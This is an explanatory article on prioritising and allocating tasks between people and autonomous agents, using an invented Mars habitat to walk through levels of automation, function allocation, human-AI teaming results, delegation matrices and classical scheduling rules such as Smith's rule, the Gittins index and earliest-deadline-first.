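# Setting task priorities between people and autonomous agents: ranking, preferences, reallocation and final authority

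## What has to be decided when people and autonomous agents share a list of tasks?

Task prioritisation between people and autonomous agents means deciding which tasks come first and who does them. An autonomous agent is a robot or software system that can choose and carry out actions without step-by-step instruction. The crew are the people who share the work with these agents and live with its consequences, whether in a spacecraft or an office. Scheduling theory, robotics, economics and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) each cover part of the problem.

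Spaceflight faced this question early because ground controllers have traditionally set the timetable. Korsmeyer, Clancy and colleagues, in *Crew-Centered Operations*, put the number of ground-generated commands for the Space Shuttle and the Space Station at about 500,000 a year on average, and argued that this way of working cannot extend beyond the neighbourhood of the Earth and Moon. The obstacle is the radio delay, which Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, put at up to 40 minutes for a round trip between Mars and Earth. Delay is a better argument than cost. Korsmeyer and colleagues also call the large ground teams a major cost driver, but their own conclusion, based on anecdotal evidence, puts flight controllers at under 1% of programme budgets.

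A crew that takes over scheduling has little time for it. Dorais and colleagues reproduce a NASA timeline for 600 days on the Martian surface in which each person has seven productive hours a day, plus one hour for monitoring, maintaining and repairing equipment. In a 90-day test in a sealed chamber at NASA's Johnson Space Center, four people spent roughly an hour and a half each day on maintenance and repair, even though they had engineers on call around the clock and only a small part of the machinery a Mars base would need.

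A similar problem now arises in office work, where one person can run several software agents at once, each working through a long chain of steps. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, observe that the outcome a user asks for is often much more explicit than the division of authority along the way. In their example, an assistant organising a busy week might be allowed to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting, and it is no use if it asks about everything.

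### A habitat with four tasks

In an invented example, the crew of a Mars habitat consists of a commander, an engineer, a scientist and a physician. They have a maintenance robot and a scheduling program that keeps the task list and works out who could do each task. Radio messages take many minutes to reach mission control on Earth. Four tasks are waiting: repairing the scrubber that removes carbon dioxide from the air, inspecting the batteries, analysing a sample, and sending stored data to Earth (the downlink).

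NASA has tried something close to this mixture. *Activity Planning for Long Duration Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues) describes control software for the same 90-day chamber test, in which wheat plants turned the crew's carbon dioxide back into oxygen. The planning software ran a four-day cycle: two days returning oxygen to the crew, one day storing it for a waste incinerator, and one day passing the incinerator's exhaust over the plants. It also scheduled people to plant and harvest the wheat. People and machines were on one list because the crew breathed the air that the machines processed. When someone entered the plant chamber, the planner signalled the software layer below it, which suspended oxygen removal and carbon dioxide injection for safety.

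To order such a list, a scheduler needs to know each task's duration, deadline and precedence. Duration is how long the task takes once started. A deadline is the latest time at which finishing still counts. The downlink, for example, has a hard deadline if the antenna is about to lose its line of sight to Earth. Precedence means that one task must wait for another, as the crew cannot send the results of the sample analysis before the analysis produces them.

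Delay cost is the loss for each unit of time that a task remains unfinished, and is usually the hardest of these facts to write down. For the scrubber, it is close to nothing while the cabin air still has some margin, then climbs steeply. For the battery inspection, it is a small chance every hour that a failing cell goes unnoticed. The sample may lose nothing for days. Schreckenghost and colleagues describe plans that give each task a window, with an earliest start and a latest stop, and let the crew move the task anywhere inside it. A window records the deadline, but by itself it treats every moment before the deadline as equally good, which would be a mistake for the scrubber.

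### Priority, allocation, authority and responsibility

"Who runs the schedule" covers at least four separate things, though people often speak of it as one. Priority is a task's claim on time, attention or resources ahead of other tasks. Allocation is the assignment of a task to a particular person or agent. Authority is the right to decide what happens and who does it, including the right to change an earlier decision. Responsibility is being answerable for the outcome.

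Suppose the scrubber's output drops during the night. The scheduling program moves the repair to the top of the list and assigns it to the robot. The engineer wakes, reads the plan and objects because the repair will use a lot of battery power and she wants to inspect the batteries first. The mission rules allow only the commander to change the order, and the commander leaves it as it is. The robot starts work, a battery fails, the freezer warms up and the sample spoils. The mission director on Earth, who approved the program's operating rules, has to explain the loss.

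The program set the order, the robot did the work, the commander had the right to change the plan, and the director was responsible for the result. The engineer understood the risk best but had no say in the decision. Her position shows why authority should be distinguished from ability, which is having the skill and resources to do a task well.

Each of the four can also change while the others stay the same. The commander could keep the repair at the top of the list but give it to the engineer instead of the robot, which changes only the allocation. The commander could also let the program reorder science tasks from now on, but not life support tasks, which would shift authority without moving any task. Responsibility is harder to transfer, because giving the work to a robot or the choice to a program does not make either of them answerable, and some person still is.

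A common rule in the design of human–machine systems is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The mission director's position breaks the first part of this rule, because the director must answer for a night's events that no signal from Earth could have reached in time. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) already described the same pattern, in which automation was creating jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

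### Supervisory control and situation awareness

Those jobs are examples of what engineers call supervisory control. A person sets goals, watches and occasionally steps in, while a computer senses, chooses and acts over short periods and under limited conditions. In direct remote control, by contrast, the person steers every movement of a distant machine. Much of the early research concerned work on the sea floor. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could jointly run underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms.

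A supervisor can trade control or share it. When control is traded, one side hands the other all or part of a task and may take it back. Dorais and colleagues describe a wheat harvest in which the crew lift trays onto a robotic carrier, which takes them to the harvesting area by itself. When control is shared, both work at the same time. For example, a crew member might operate a rover's camera while the rover continues on its route.

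Either arrangement depends on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For the scrubber, a person would need to know the carbon dioxide reading, recognise that a filter is saturated (and that the sensor is not wrong), and foresee when the air will become unsafe. Someone who knows only the reading can confirm that a task exists but has little basis for ranking it.

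Automation tends to reduce people's awareness of the work. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an American expert committee, attributes this loss to lapses in monitoring, misplaced trust, poor feedback from the machine, and the lower engagement of people who have less to do. People also turn to other work when a task is automated, which is often the reason for automating it. Performance is then better while all goes well but may be worse when something fails. The committee found that intermediate levels of automation preserve more awareness than full automation, though generally not enough to solve the problem. This is awkward for a shared task list because the person with the right to change the order may be the one who has followed it least.

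### Levels of automation

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the American aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a person used to carry out, which makes it sound like a matter of yes or no. Sheridan and Verplank instead proposed a ten-step scale of how much the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated it in the form that most later work uses. Here is the scale applied to a single decision in the habitat.

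| Level | What the computer does | Choosing the robot's next task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The commander chooses and directs the robot |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The program lists every task the robot could do |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The program lists two |
| 4 | Suggests one | The program recommends the scrubber repair |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The repair starts when the commander agrees |
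| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time | The repair starts in ten minutes unless the commander stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The repair starts and a notice appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The commander has to look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | A notice may or may not appear |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The commander has no part in it |

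If the commander is busy or asleep, the robot waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, so the step between them matters more than its place in the middle of the scale suggests. The level can also depend on how far away a person is. When a signal takes 40 minutes for the round trip, a ten-minute veto period puts the program at level 6 for the commander but, in effect, at level 7 for mission control, which learns of the repair after it has begun. A level therefore applies to one decision in relation to one person, not to the machine as a whole.

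Parasuraman and colleagues refined this by dividing work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. In the battery inspection, the robot might measure every cell unaided and the program might work out which cells are weakening, both at a high level of automation. The engineer could still decide whether to replace a cell, and the robot could then replace it. A single level for the whole system would hide the fact that a person makes the only decision of consequence. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that these levels should be chosen with care because automation changes what people do, rather than only reducing their work.

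Dorais and colleagues use "level of autonomy" more loosely, to mean how complex a command the machine accepts, how many of its subsystems run by themselves, when it may override a person, or how long it operates alone. A rover that can act on an order to find evidence of layering in a rock has more autonomy than one that must be told to go straight for ten metres. They use "adjustable autonomy" for a system's ability to change level while it is running, whether a person or the system itself makes the change.

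According to the National Academies committee, some researchers consider such scales unscientific and of little use, tied to a fixed division of labour, and wrong to treat people and machines as interchangeable. The automation researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley replied that the scales give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, help predict effects on workload and awareness, and allow the level to change over time. Their reply looks right about the fixed division of labour, since nothing in the table prevents a commander from moving the robot from level 5 to level 7 at bedtime. The charge of interchangeability is harder to answer. A scale that treats any control the machine gains as control the person loses has no obvious place for the wheat harvest, where neither side could finish without the other. A single scale also doesn't help much with several machines at once, and the committee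 listed the management of multiple AI systems, each perhaps at a different level, as a gap in research.

The scale also explains little of what happened that night in the habitat. It describes who has authority over a decision, but not whether the scrubber should come before the batteries or who is accountable for the sample.

### Mixed-initiative planning

Supervisory control starts from goals that someone has already ranked. In mixed-initiative planning, the person and the software build and revise the plan together, and either may propose a change. Without this collaboration, planning is slow. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that Shuttle planners made their plans months before a flight and then set aside eight hours a day for replanning during it.

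Dorais and colleagues imagine a morning at a Mars base. The crew of six reviews how the life support ran overnight, notes unfinished work and reads any changes from Earth to the mission's objectives. An inspection may have shown that a wick in the water system needs replacing earlier than planned, or a rover's soil results may be interesting enough to justify more samples. The crew enters the changes and its preferences, and the software builds a revised plan.

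Schreckenghost and colleagues list what people should be able to change. Users can postpone a goal to a later plan or choose the order of parallel tasks, which changes priorities. They can exclude an agent from an activity or assign a qualified one, which changes the allocation. They can also correct the planner's assumptions about supplies, or override a constraint that does not fit an unusual day. Authority was also adjustable, since the planner in their systems allocated control of each task and the user could change this while the plan was running. The list does not include responsibility, and it is hard to see how users could adjust that.

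They wanted to keep people involved mainly because situations could arise that the software's builders did not foresee, and because someone needs to check that a changed goal does not endanger the crew. They also expected some control over the timetable to be good for morale. But they recognised that in a critical or time-limited activity there may be no time for a person to help replan, and the plan may have to be updated afterwards to reflect what happened.

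A right to propose is also weaker than a right to decide. If the program proposes the scrubber and the engineer proposes the batteries, mixed initiative allows both proposals, but a rule or the commander must still decide between them. The same problem arises with software agents in an office, where there is often no commander. Mirsky and colleagues note that connecting agents and tools through shared protocols does not establish who is responsible for a subtask, or how the plan should change when one participant cannot do its part.

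## Who should do each task, the person or the agent?

Engineers call this question function allocation, and the classic way to answer it is to compare what people and machines do well. The best-known comparison comes from air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) advised the US board that was planning a new control system. Its ten authors, all psychologists, listed six abilities for people and six for machines.

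| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint signals | Responding quickly |
| Recognising things under changing conditions | Applying force smoothly and powerfully |
| Improvising | Repeating routine work with few errors |
| Storing large amounts of information for years | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Recalling the relevant part of it | Deducing results from given rules |
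| Reasoning from many examples to a new principle | Doing several things at once |

Some entries were based on measurements. For example, a person can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night, but needs more than a tenth of a second to start moving a control after a signal. Fitts and colleagues admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion.

In the Mars habitat, the lists suggest that the engineer should repair the scrubber if the fault is unfamiliar, because the repair calls for improvisation. They also suggest that the robot should inspect the battery, because the inspection repeats the same measurement on each cell.

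Fitts and colleagues thought that dividing tasks required more than a comparison of abilities. They wanted human jobs to be active and interesting, and they warned against having people monitor automatic machines, because people who are idle for long stretches grow bored and sometimes fall asleep. Railways had long relied on people to keep traffic moving and mainly on automatic equipment to prevent collisions. Fitts and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement for aviation, in which machines would check people. According to the report's foreword, some readers would probably disagree.

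### Objections to the list

An obvious weakness of a two-column list is that machines change. Fitts and colleagues conceded that they could not foresee what engineers would build. In 1951 no machine could reason inductively, from examples to a principle, but machine learning now does much of this. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review of research relevant to nuclear power plants, argues that newer systems sometimes match or exceed people at tasks that once seemed uniquely human. The list may therefore no longer have a role in allocation.

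Updating the list could deal with that, but it would not answer the objection Dekker and Woods (2002) raised in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (short for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that such lists treat a machine as a substitute for a person, when in practice automation transforms the work and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. They thought a more pressing question about people and machines was "How do we make them get along together?"

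If the robot takes over the scrubber repair, the engineer does not get all three hours back, because she has to lay out the parts, keep people out of the robot's way and check the result. She also gets less practice at repairing scrubbers, which will matter when the robot breaks down. Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them.

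Dekker and Woods concluded that methods based on substitution cannot provide progress, which is slightly too strong. Reviewing the repair is a task with a duration, so a scheduler can list it with the other tasks. The loss of practice is harder to include because it builds up over months and would not show in any single day's plan.

### Work demands and interdependence

Later methods begin with what the work demands and who depends on whom to do it. Roth and colleagues reviewed function allocation in 2019 and concluded that it is fundamentally a matter of exploring trade-offs among alternative arrangements, according to *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024). For example, the arrangement that finishes the work soonest might break the engineer's day into short, interrupted tasks.

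Baber and colleagues use a version of coactive design, a method that rates each team member twice for every function, as a possible performer and as a possible supporter of someone else. A performer scores 3 if it can do the job without help, 2 if it can do it but not with full reliability, 1 if it can do only parts and needs support, and 0 if it cannot do it. The supporter's ratings show whether help would improve efficiency or reliability, or is necessary. In the battery inspection, the robot might be able to measure every cell but not open the cabinet. Unlike Fitts's columns, coactive ratings would show that the robot needs the engineer for a few minutes at the start, which ties their schedules together.

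The individual ratings are more useful than their totals. Baber and colleagues simulated a maze game with four software agents and no people, and two of the agents each scored 9 in total as performers. Anyone who allocated work by the totals would treat these two as interchangeable, even though one could collect tokens but needed support to help its teammates, while the other helped teammates without difficulty but could not collect tokens.

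Some functions don't need to be assigned to a person or an agent. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* describes a rule for advanced reactors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted in 2024. Under the rule, applicants could also allocate safety functions to passive features, such as cooling by natural circulation, and to inherent ones, such as a nuclear reaction that slows as the reactor heats up. In the habitat, a larger reserve of breathable air would do part of the scrubber's job and give everyone more time to repair it.

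### Allocation as an optimisation problem

Many of the methods published since 1983 are qualitative, according to the same review. *A Computational Framework for Optimal Adaptive Function Allocation* (Byeon, Choi and Hwang, 2024) is among the papers that propose a quantitative one. In the simplest version of the mathematics, *i* is a performer (the engineer or the robot), *j* is a task, and *p(i, j)* is the number of hours that performer *i* needs for task *j*.

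- **Decision variables:** *x(i, j)* = 1 if performer *i* does task *j*, and 0 if not.
- **Objective:** minimise *T*, the time at which the last task ends.
- **Every task has exactly one performer:** the sum of *x(i, j)* over all performers equals 1, for each task *j*.
- **Nobody works past *T*:** the sum of *p(i, j)* × *x(i, j)* over all tasks is at most *T*, for each performer *i*.
- **Nobody does a task they are unable to do:** *x(i, j)* = 0 for every such pair.

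Suppose the repair takes the engineer 3 hours and the robot 4. The inspection takes her 2 hours and the robot 6, because the robot has a single probe and moves it slowly. If we ignore the few minutes at the cabinet door, there are four possible plans.

| Repair | Inspection | Engineer works | Robot works | Everything finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Engineer | 5 hours | 0 hours | 5 hours |
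| Robot | Engineer | 2 hours | 4 hours | **4 hours** |
| Engineer | Robot | 3 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Robot | Robot | 0 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |

The engineer is faster at both tasks, but the quickest plan is to have the robot do the repair. Dividing the tasks according to Fitts's lists takes 6 hours, which is longer than having the engineer do both.

Economists explain this kind of result by comparative advantage, which depends on what each party gives up by doing a task. In the 3 hours the repair takes her, the engineer could do one and a half inspections. In the 4 hours it takes the robot, the robot could do only two-thirds of one. The robot gives up less, so if they split the work, it should do the repair. But comparative advantage does not show that they should split the work. If the robot needed 6 hours for the repair, it would still give up less than she does, but splitting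 the work would take 6 hours and she would finish sooner alone.

If the engineer must spend 1.5 hours checking the robot's repair, but her own repairs need no such check, the answer reverses. She cannot begin the check until the robot finishes at hour 4, so the total is 5.5 hours, against 5 if she does both tasks. The constraints above would still allow *T* to be 4, because she has only 3.5 hours of work and the robot has 4. The model also needs start times and a precedence constraint requiring the check to start no earlier than the end of the repair. With these figures, any check longer than an hour makes it quicker for the engineer to do both tasks.

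A crew may care about more than the finishing time. Even with the check, the robot's help cuts the engineer's work from 5 hours to 3.5 and leaves her two free hours in the middle, so a crew that is short of working time might accept the extra half-hour. A crew that is short of air probably wouldn't, because the scrubber is running after 3 hours if the engineer starts with the repair, but only after 4 if the robot does it, or 5.5 if nobody may switch the scrubber on before the check.

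The check may also find a fault, and the work must then be redone. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of a worker who can hand tasks to an AI system, includes an expected cost of correction, which is the chance that the system gets the task wrong, times the chance that the worker catches the error, times the cost of redoing the work. If the robot botches one repair in five, the engineer catches nine in ten of the failures, and redoing a repair takes three hours, she should expect an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 3 = 0.54 hours of rework per repair. One repair in fifty will have a fault that nobody notices. In the same model, a shortage of time or attention can make careful checking impossible, and workers then delegate more or check less, which is a concern when a crew is tired.

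Other versions take into account the state of the people involved. *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming* (Begum and Aqlan, 2025) describes one that uses models of trust and workload to reallocate tasks as work proceeds. Its designers tested it in simulation, as did those of several other methods in the review, so it is hard to tell how well such methods would work for a real crew.

### When a person and an AI system share one task

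The engineer and the robot had separate tasks, but much of the experimental research puts a person and an AI system on the same task, usually with the system advising and the person deciding. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 such experiments in a preregistered meta-analysis. They searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

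Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each of the 370 results from these experiments as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a correction for small samples. Combinations beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. They did less well when compared with whichever of the two did better alone.

| Combination against the better of the two alone | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
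|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Giving the whole task to the stronger party would therefore have worked better on average. The gain for creative work could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between creative work and decisions was statistically significant. Results also varied widely between experiments.

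Two tasks from a single study show why relative ability matters. The AI system was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system's advice, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the advice.

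The averages are limited evidence about how to divide a list of tasks. Only 3 of the experiments assigned separate sub-tasks to the person and the AI system in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be chance. The meta-analysis also left out work that neither party can do alone, such as the wheat harvest that Dorais and colleagues describe. Scores on a single shared task do not measure the time that two parties save by working on different tasks at once, which was the whole benefit in the habitat. The results do count against a common compromise, in which the weaker party reviews each of the stronger party's decisions and has the final say.

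Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Experiments that divided the labour tended to do better on both measures. This is encouraging for splitting up a task list, but the analysis was exploratory, and those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they regard as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

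### Delegation matrices

In the worked example, the best plan depended on whether a person had to check the robot's repair. A delegation matrix is a table for making that kind of decision in advance. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes one for office teams that use AI. The team rates each task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can check the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI system has done on that type of task. The ratings determine which of four tiers the task belongs to, or whether AI is banned from it.

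| Definition, ease of checking and track record | Low cost of error | Medium cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well defined, easy to check, mature record | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Well defined, easy to check, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Well defined, moderately easy to check, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Moderate on both, established record | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
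| Moderate on both, emerging record | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Poorly defined or hard to check | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| No record | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | No AI |

In tier 1, a person does the work with some help from AI. In tier 2, the AI system produces the result and a person reviews all of it before use. In tier 3, people check a sample of the results afterwards, starting at 20%. In tier 4, the system works alone within set limits, with periodic audits. Every result has a named human owner, whatever the tier.

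Bara recommends at least three working cycles before promotion from tier 1 to tier 2, five more before tier 3 and eight more before tier 4, with few errors and no critical ones. Demotion is immediate after a critical error, and any team member can order it without approval.

An error in the scrubber repair could have very serious consequences, so even a robot with a mature record would stay in tier 2, and a person would have to review every repair. In the worked example, that review takes 1.5 hours, which makes it quicker for the engineer to do the job herself. The downlink is easy to check, and an error does little harm if there is another chance to send the data tomorrow, so the scheduling program could eventually handle it at tier 4.

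*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) is less strict about tasks that are hard to check. It would give them to highly trusted delegates or use resource-intensive oversight, whereas Bara bans AI from them when errors have serious consequences. Under Bara's rule, an agent with no record may not do any task where errors have serious consequences, and it can improve its record only through work at lower tiers. A robot that had never repaired a scrubber could not earn permission to do so unless the crew found a harmless version of the job, such as practice on a spare unit.

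*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) replaces the cells of a matrix with a probability threshold that rises with the severity of the action. An agent may act if the probability is high enough that the action fits what the person meant, has sufficient evidence behind it, follows procedure and is within the institution's rules. This avoids sudden jumps between tiers, but somebody has to estimate the probability.

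Bara has not tested the matrix on real teams. He illustrates it with an invented six-person software team, and describes the cycle counts, sampling rates and error limits as reasoned estimates that need calibration. The method also assumes that a person hands over a task and gets back a result to check, which fits poorly when someone works out a plan with an AI system over a long conversation. It also doesn't cover agents that delegate to other agents, as the habitat's scheduling program does when it gives the robot a job.

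## When is a fixed ranking of tasks enough, and when does it fail?

Once tasks are assigned, each person or robot still needs to know which one to do first. The simplest method is a fixed ranking, which someone sets in advance and everybody follows whatever happens later. A priority score is a little more flexible. It is computed from a single task's properties and state, and whoever is free takes the task with the highest score. In a few well-defined situations, there are proofs that no other method does better than a score.

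### Delay cost divided by duration

A fixed ranking is most clearly enough when one worker has several tasks that are all ready to start, and each task's delay cost grows at a constant rate. Suppose the engineer has these three tasks.

| Task | Delay cost per hour | Duration | Delay cost ÷ duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 hours | 2 |
| B | 4 | 1 hour | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 hours | 1 |

If she ranks them by delay cost alone, she does A, C and then B, which finish after 3, 8 and 9 hours. The total delay cost is 6 × 3 + 5 × 8 + 4 × 9 = 94. Smith's rule, a classical scheduling principle (Ayalon and Cohen, 2026, *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times*), orders tasks by delay cost divided by duration, highest first. It gives B, A, C, with a total delay cost of 4 × 1 + 6 × 4 + 5 × 9 = 73. B has the lowest delay cost of the three, but doing it first delays the others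 by only an hour.

The proof that no order has a lower total delay cost relies on swapping two neighbouring tasks. Let *w(i)* be the hourly delay cost of task *i* and *p(i)* its duration, and suppose that task *i* starts at time *t* and task *j* follows immediately.

- *i* then *j* costs *w(i)* × (*t* + *p(i)*) + *w(j)* × (*t* + *p(i)* + *p(j)*).
- *j* then *i* costs *w(j)* × (*t* + *p(j)*) + *w(i)* × (*t* + *p(i)* + *p(j)*).

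Subtracting one from the other shows that putting *j* first saves *w(j)* × *p(i)* − *w(i)* × *p(j)*, which is positive exactly when *w(j)* ÷ *p(j)* is greater than *w(i)* ÷ *p(i)*. The swap doesn't affect any other task, because the pair takes the same time in either order. If the tasks don't run from highest ratio to lowest, some task is directly in front of one with a higher ratio, and swapping those two lowers the total. So only an order from highest ratio to lowest can have the lowest total (tied tasks can go either way). Starting from A, C, B, swapping C and B saves 15 and then swapping A and B saves 6, which brings the total from 94 down to 73.

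One number per task is enough here because the starting time *t* cancels out of the calculation. *A Fast Greedy Algorithm with a 0.45 Approximation Guarantee* (2026) applies the same swap to a problem in which a task's value is divided by its finishing time, where *t* does not cancel. Suppose a quick test of a sample has a value of 1 and takes an hour, and a full test has a value of 3 and takes two hours. If work starts at once, the quick test should go first, for a total of 2 against about 1.83. If work starts more than an hour from now, the full test should go first. The scrubber's place on the list also depends on the time, because its delay cost does not grow at a steady rate.

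Smith's rule is less sensitive to errors in durations, which are usually guesses. Suppose every task takes at least as long as its estimate and at most α times as long. Ayalon and Cohen prove that, with one worker, ordering by the estimates gives a weighted sum of completion times at most √α times that of the best order. If tasks can take up to four times as long as expected, the sum is at most twice the best possible. They also prove that no deterministic method can guarantee a lower ratio without interrupting tasks, even if it uses α.

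For example, suppose one repair is estimated to take 1 hour and has a delay cost of 1 an hour, while another is estimated to take 2 hours and has a delay cost of 2 an hour. Their ratios of delay cost to estimated time are equal, so either could go first. If the 1-hour repair goes first but takes 4 hours, the total delay cost is 1 × 4 + 2 × 6 = 16. The other order would have given 2 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 10. The damage comes from uneven errors, since an engineer who underestimates every job by the same factor still gets the right order.

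The rule guarantees less when there are several workers. *Faster Minimization of Total Weighted Completion Time on Parallel Machines* (2025) restates a standard result that, with identical workers, at least one best plan has each worker do their tasks in Smith's order. But someone must still divide the tasks among the workers. According to Ayalon and Cohen, giving the next task on a single list to whoever is free can make the total weighted completion time about 21% higher than under the best plan, even when every task's duration is known exactly.

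*Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020), which consists of chapters from an unfinished textbook, sets out the assumptions behind such results. Every task is available from the start, none has a deadline, none has to wait for another, and no task's duration depends on the one before it. Even the last assumption can fail in a small habitat if the robot has to change tools between tasks, because the time for each task then depends on its predecessor. Finding the quickest order becomes a version of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour of a set of cities.

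### Tasks of uncertain length

Smith's rule assumes that a task's length is known, but the engineer often learns how long a job will take only by starting it. The best-known theorem for this situation is that always working on the option with the highest Gittins index gives the greatest expected total reward. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the index by comparing each uncertain option with a fixed reward that you could stop and take at any moment. The option's index is the size of reward at which you would be indifferent between stopping now and carrying on a little longer.

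Scully and Terenin illustrate this with boxes. You have a prize of 10 and may pay 1 to open either of two closed boxes, but you can keep only one prize. Box 1 contains 14 or nothing, with equal chances. Box 2 contains 18 with a chance of one in five, and otherwise nothing. If you look only one step ahead, box 1 seems better, since it adds 1 on average and box 2 adds 0.6. But if the first box is empty, you can still open the other. With that option included, starting with box 2 gives 11.4 on average and starting with box 1 gives 11.3. The indices are 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2, so they correctly rank box 2 first.

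In scheduling, when a delay to any task is equally bad, the index measures expected working time per completed task. Suppose the engineer has an even chance of finding an air leak in the first hour, but if she doesn't, the search will take nine hours in all. She also has a routine job that takes exactly three hours. She should search for an hour first, because that hour has an even chance of finishing the task, a rate of two hours per completion, compared with three for the routine job. If she finds nothing, she should turn to the routine job, because the search now needs another eight hours. The two finishing times then add up to 10.5 hours on average, compared with 13 if she searches until she finds the leak and 11 if she does the routine job first, as the search's average length of five hours would suggest.

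The engineer's order changes as she works, so it is no longer a fixed ranking. Each number is still a priority score, because it depends only on its own task. For the theorem to hold, she must know the probabilities and work on one task at a time. What happens in one task must reveal nothing about another, and a task must change only while she works on it. New tasks can arrive at random at a steady average rate, but not in an arbitrary pattern.

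Several of these conditions do not hold in the habitat. The batteries weaken while the robot is repairing the scrubber. A fault in the power supply could cause trouble in both, so what the robot learns about one is evidence about the other. The robot might also replace a cell without inspecting it, and Scully and Terenin list optional inspection among the cases where the index may not be optimal. They argue that the index often performs well in such cases, and they see its failures as evidence of how rich these problems are rather than as a reason to abandon the method.

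### Deadlines

Delay cost per hour is a poor description of a task with a deadline. Suppose the robot has to clean a filter every 5 hours, which takes 2 hours, and check the batteries every 7 hours, which takes 4 hours. It must finish each round before the next one is due, and it can interrupt one task to do the other. The work takes up 2/5 + 4/7, or about 97%, of its time.

*Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* (Liu and Layland, 1973) compares two ways to set task priorities on computers that control industrial equipment. Under rate-monotonic priority, the task that recurs most often always goes first. Under earliest-deadline-first, the computer does whichever task is due soonest, so the order can change from one round to the next.

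| Hours | Rate-monotonic | Earliest deadline first |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Filter | Filter |
| 2–5 | Batteries (3 of 4 hours done) | Batteries (3 of 4 hours done) |
| 5–6 | Filter again | Batteries, finished with an hour to spare |
| 6–7 | Filter; the batteries miss their deadline at hour 7 | Filter again |
| 7–8 | | Filter, finished two hours early |

At hour 5 the filter needs cleaning again. That job isn't due until hour 10, while the batteries are due at hour 7, but a fixed ranking doesn't let the robot act on that difference. Reversing the ranking doesn't help, because the batteries would then take the first four hours and leave only one hour for the two-hour filter job due at hour 5. Earliest-deadline-first scheduling meets every deadline and leaves the robot one free hour in every 35.

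Liu and Layland proved that if any fixed ranking can meet all the deadlines, the rate-monotonic one can too. They did this by swapping neighbouring tasks in the ranking, as in the proof of Smith's rule. They also showed that, with *m* recurring tasks, rate-monotonic priority always meets every deadline if the total load is at most *m* × (2^(1/*m*) − 1). This limit is about 83% for two tasks and 78% for three, and it approaches 69% as the number grows. Earliest-deadline-first meets every deadline if and only if the load is at most 100%. These results apply to tasks that recur at regular intervals, take a constant time and are independent of one another, when switching between them takes no time.

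A fixed ranking may still work when the load is above the bound. *Rate Monotonic vs. EDF* (Buttazzo, 2005) cites a statistical study in which randomly generated sets of tasks could load the processor to about 88% under rate-monotonic priority. The load can reach 100% if every interval divides evenly into all the longer ones. In one of Buttazzo's examples, three tasks of 2 hours each recur every 4, 8 and 12 hours, for a load of 92%, and lengthening any of them makes the least frequent one late. If the least frequent task instead recurs every 16 hours, it can take 4 hours and the schedule works at 100%. A crew that can choose how often to do routine maintenance could therefore keep a fixed ranking by choosing intervals that divide evenly.

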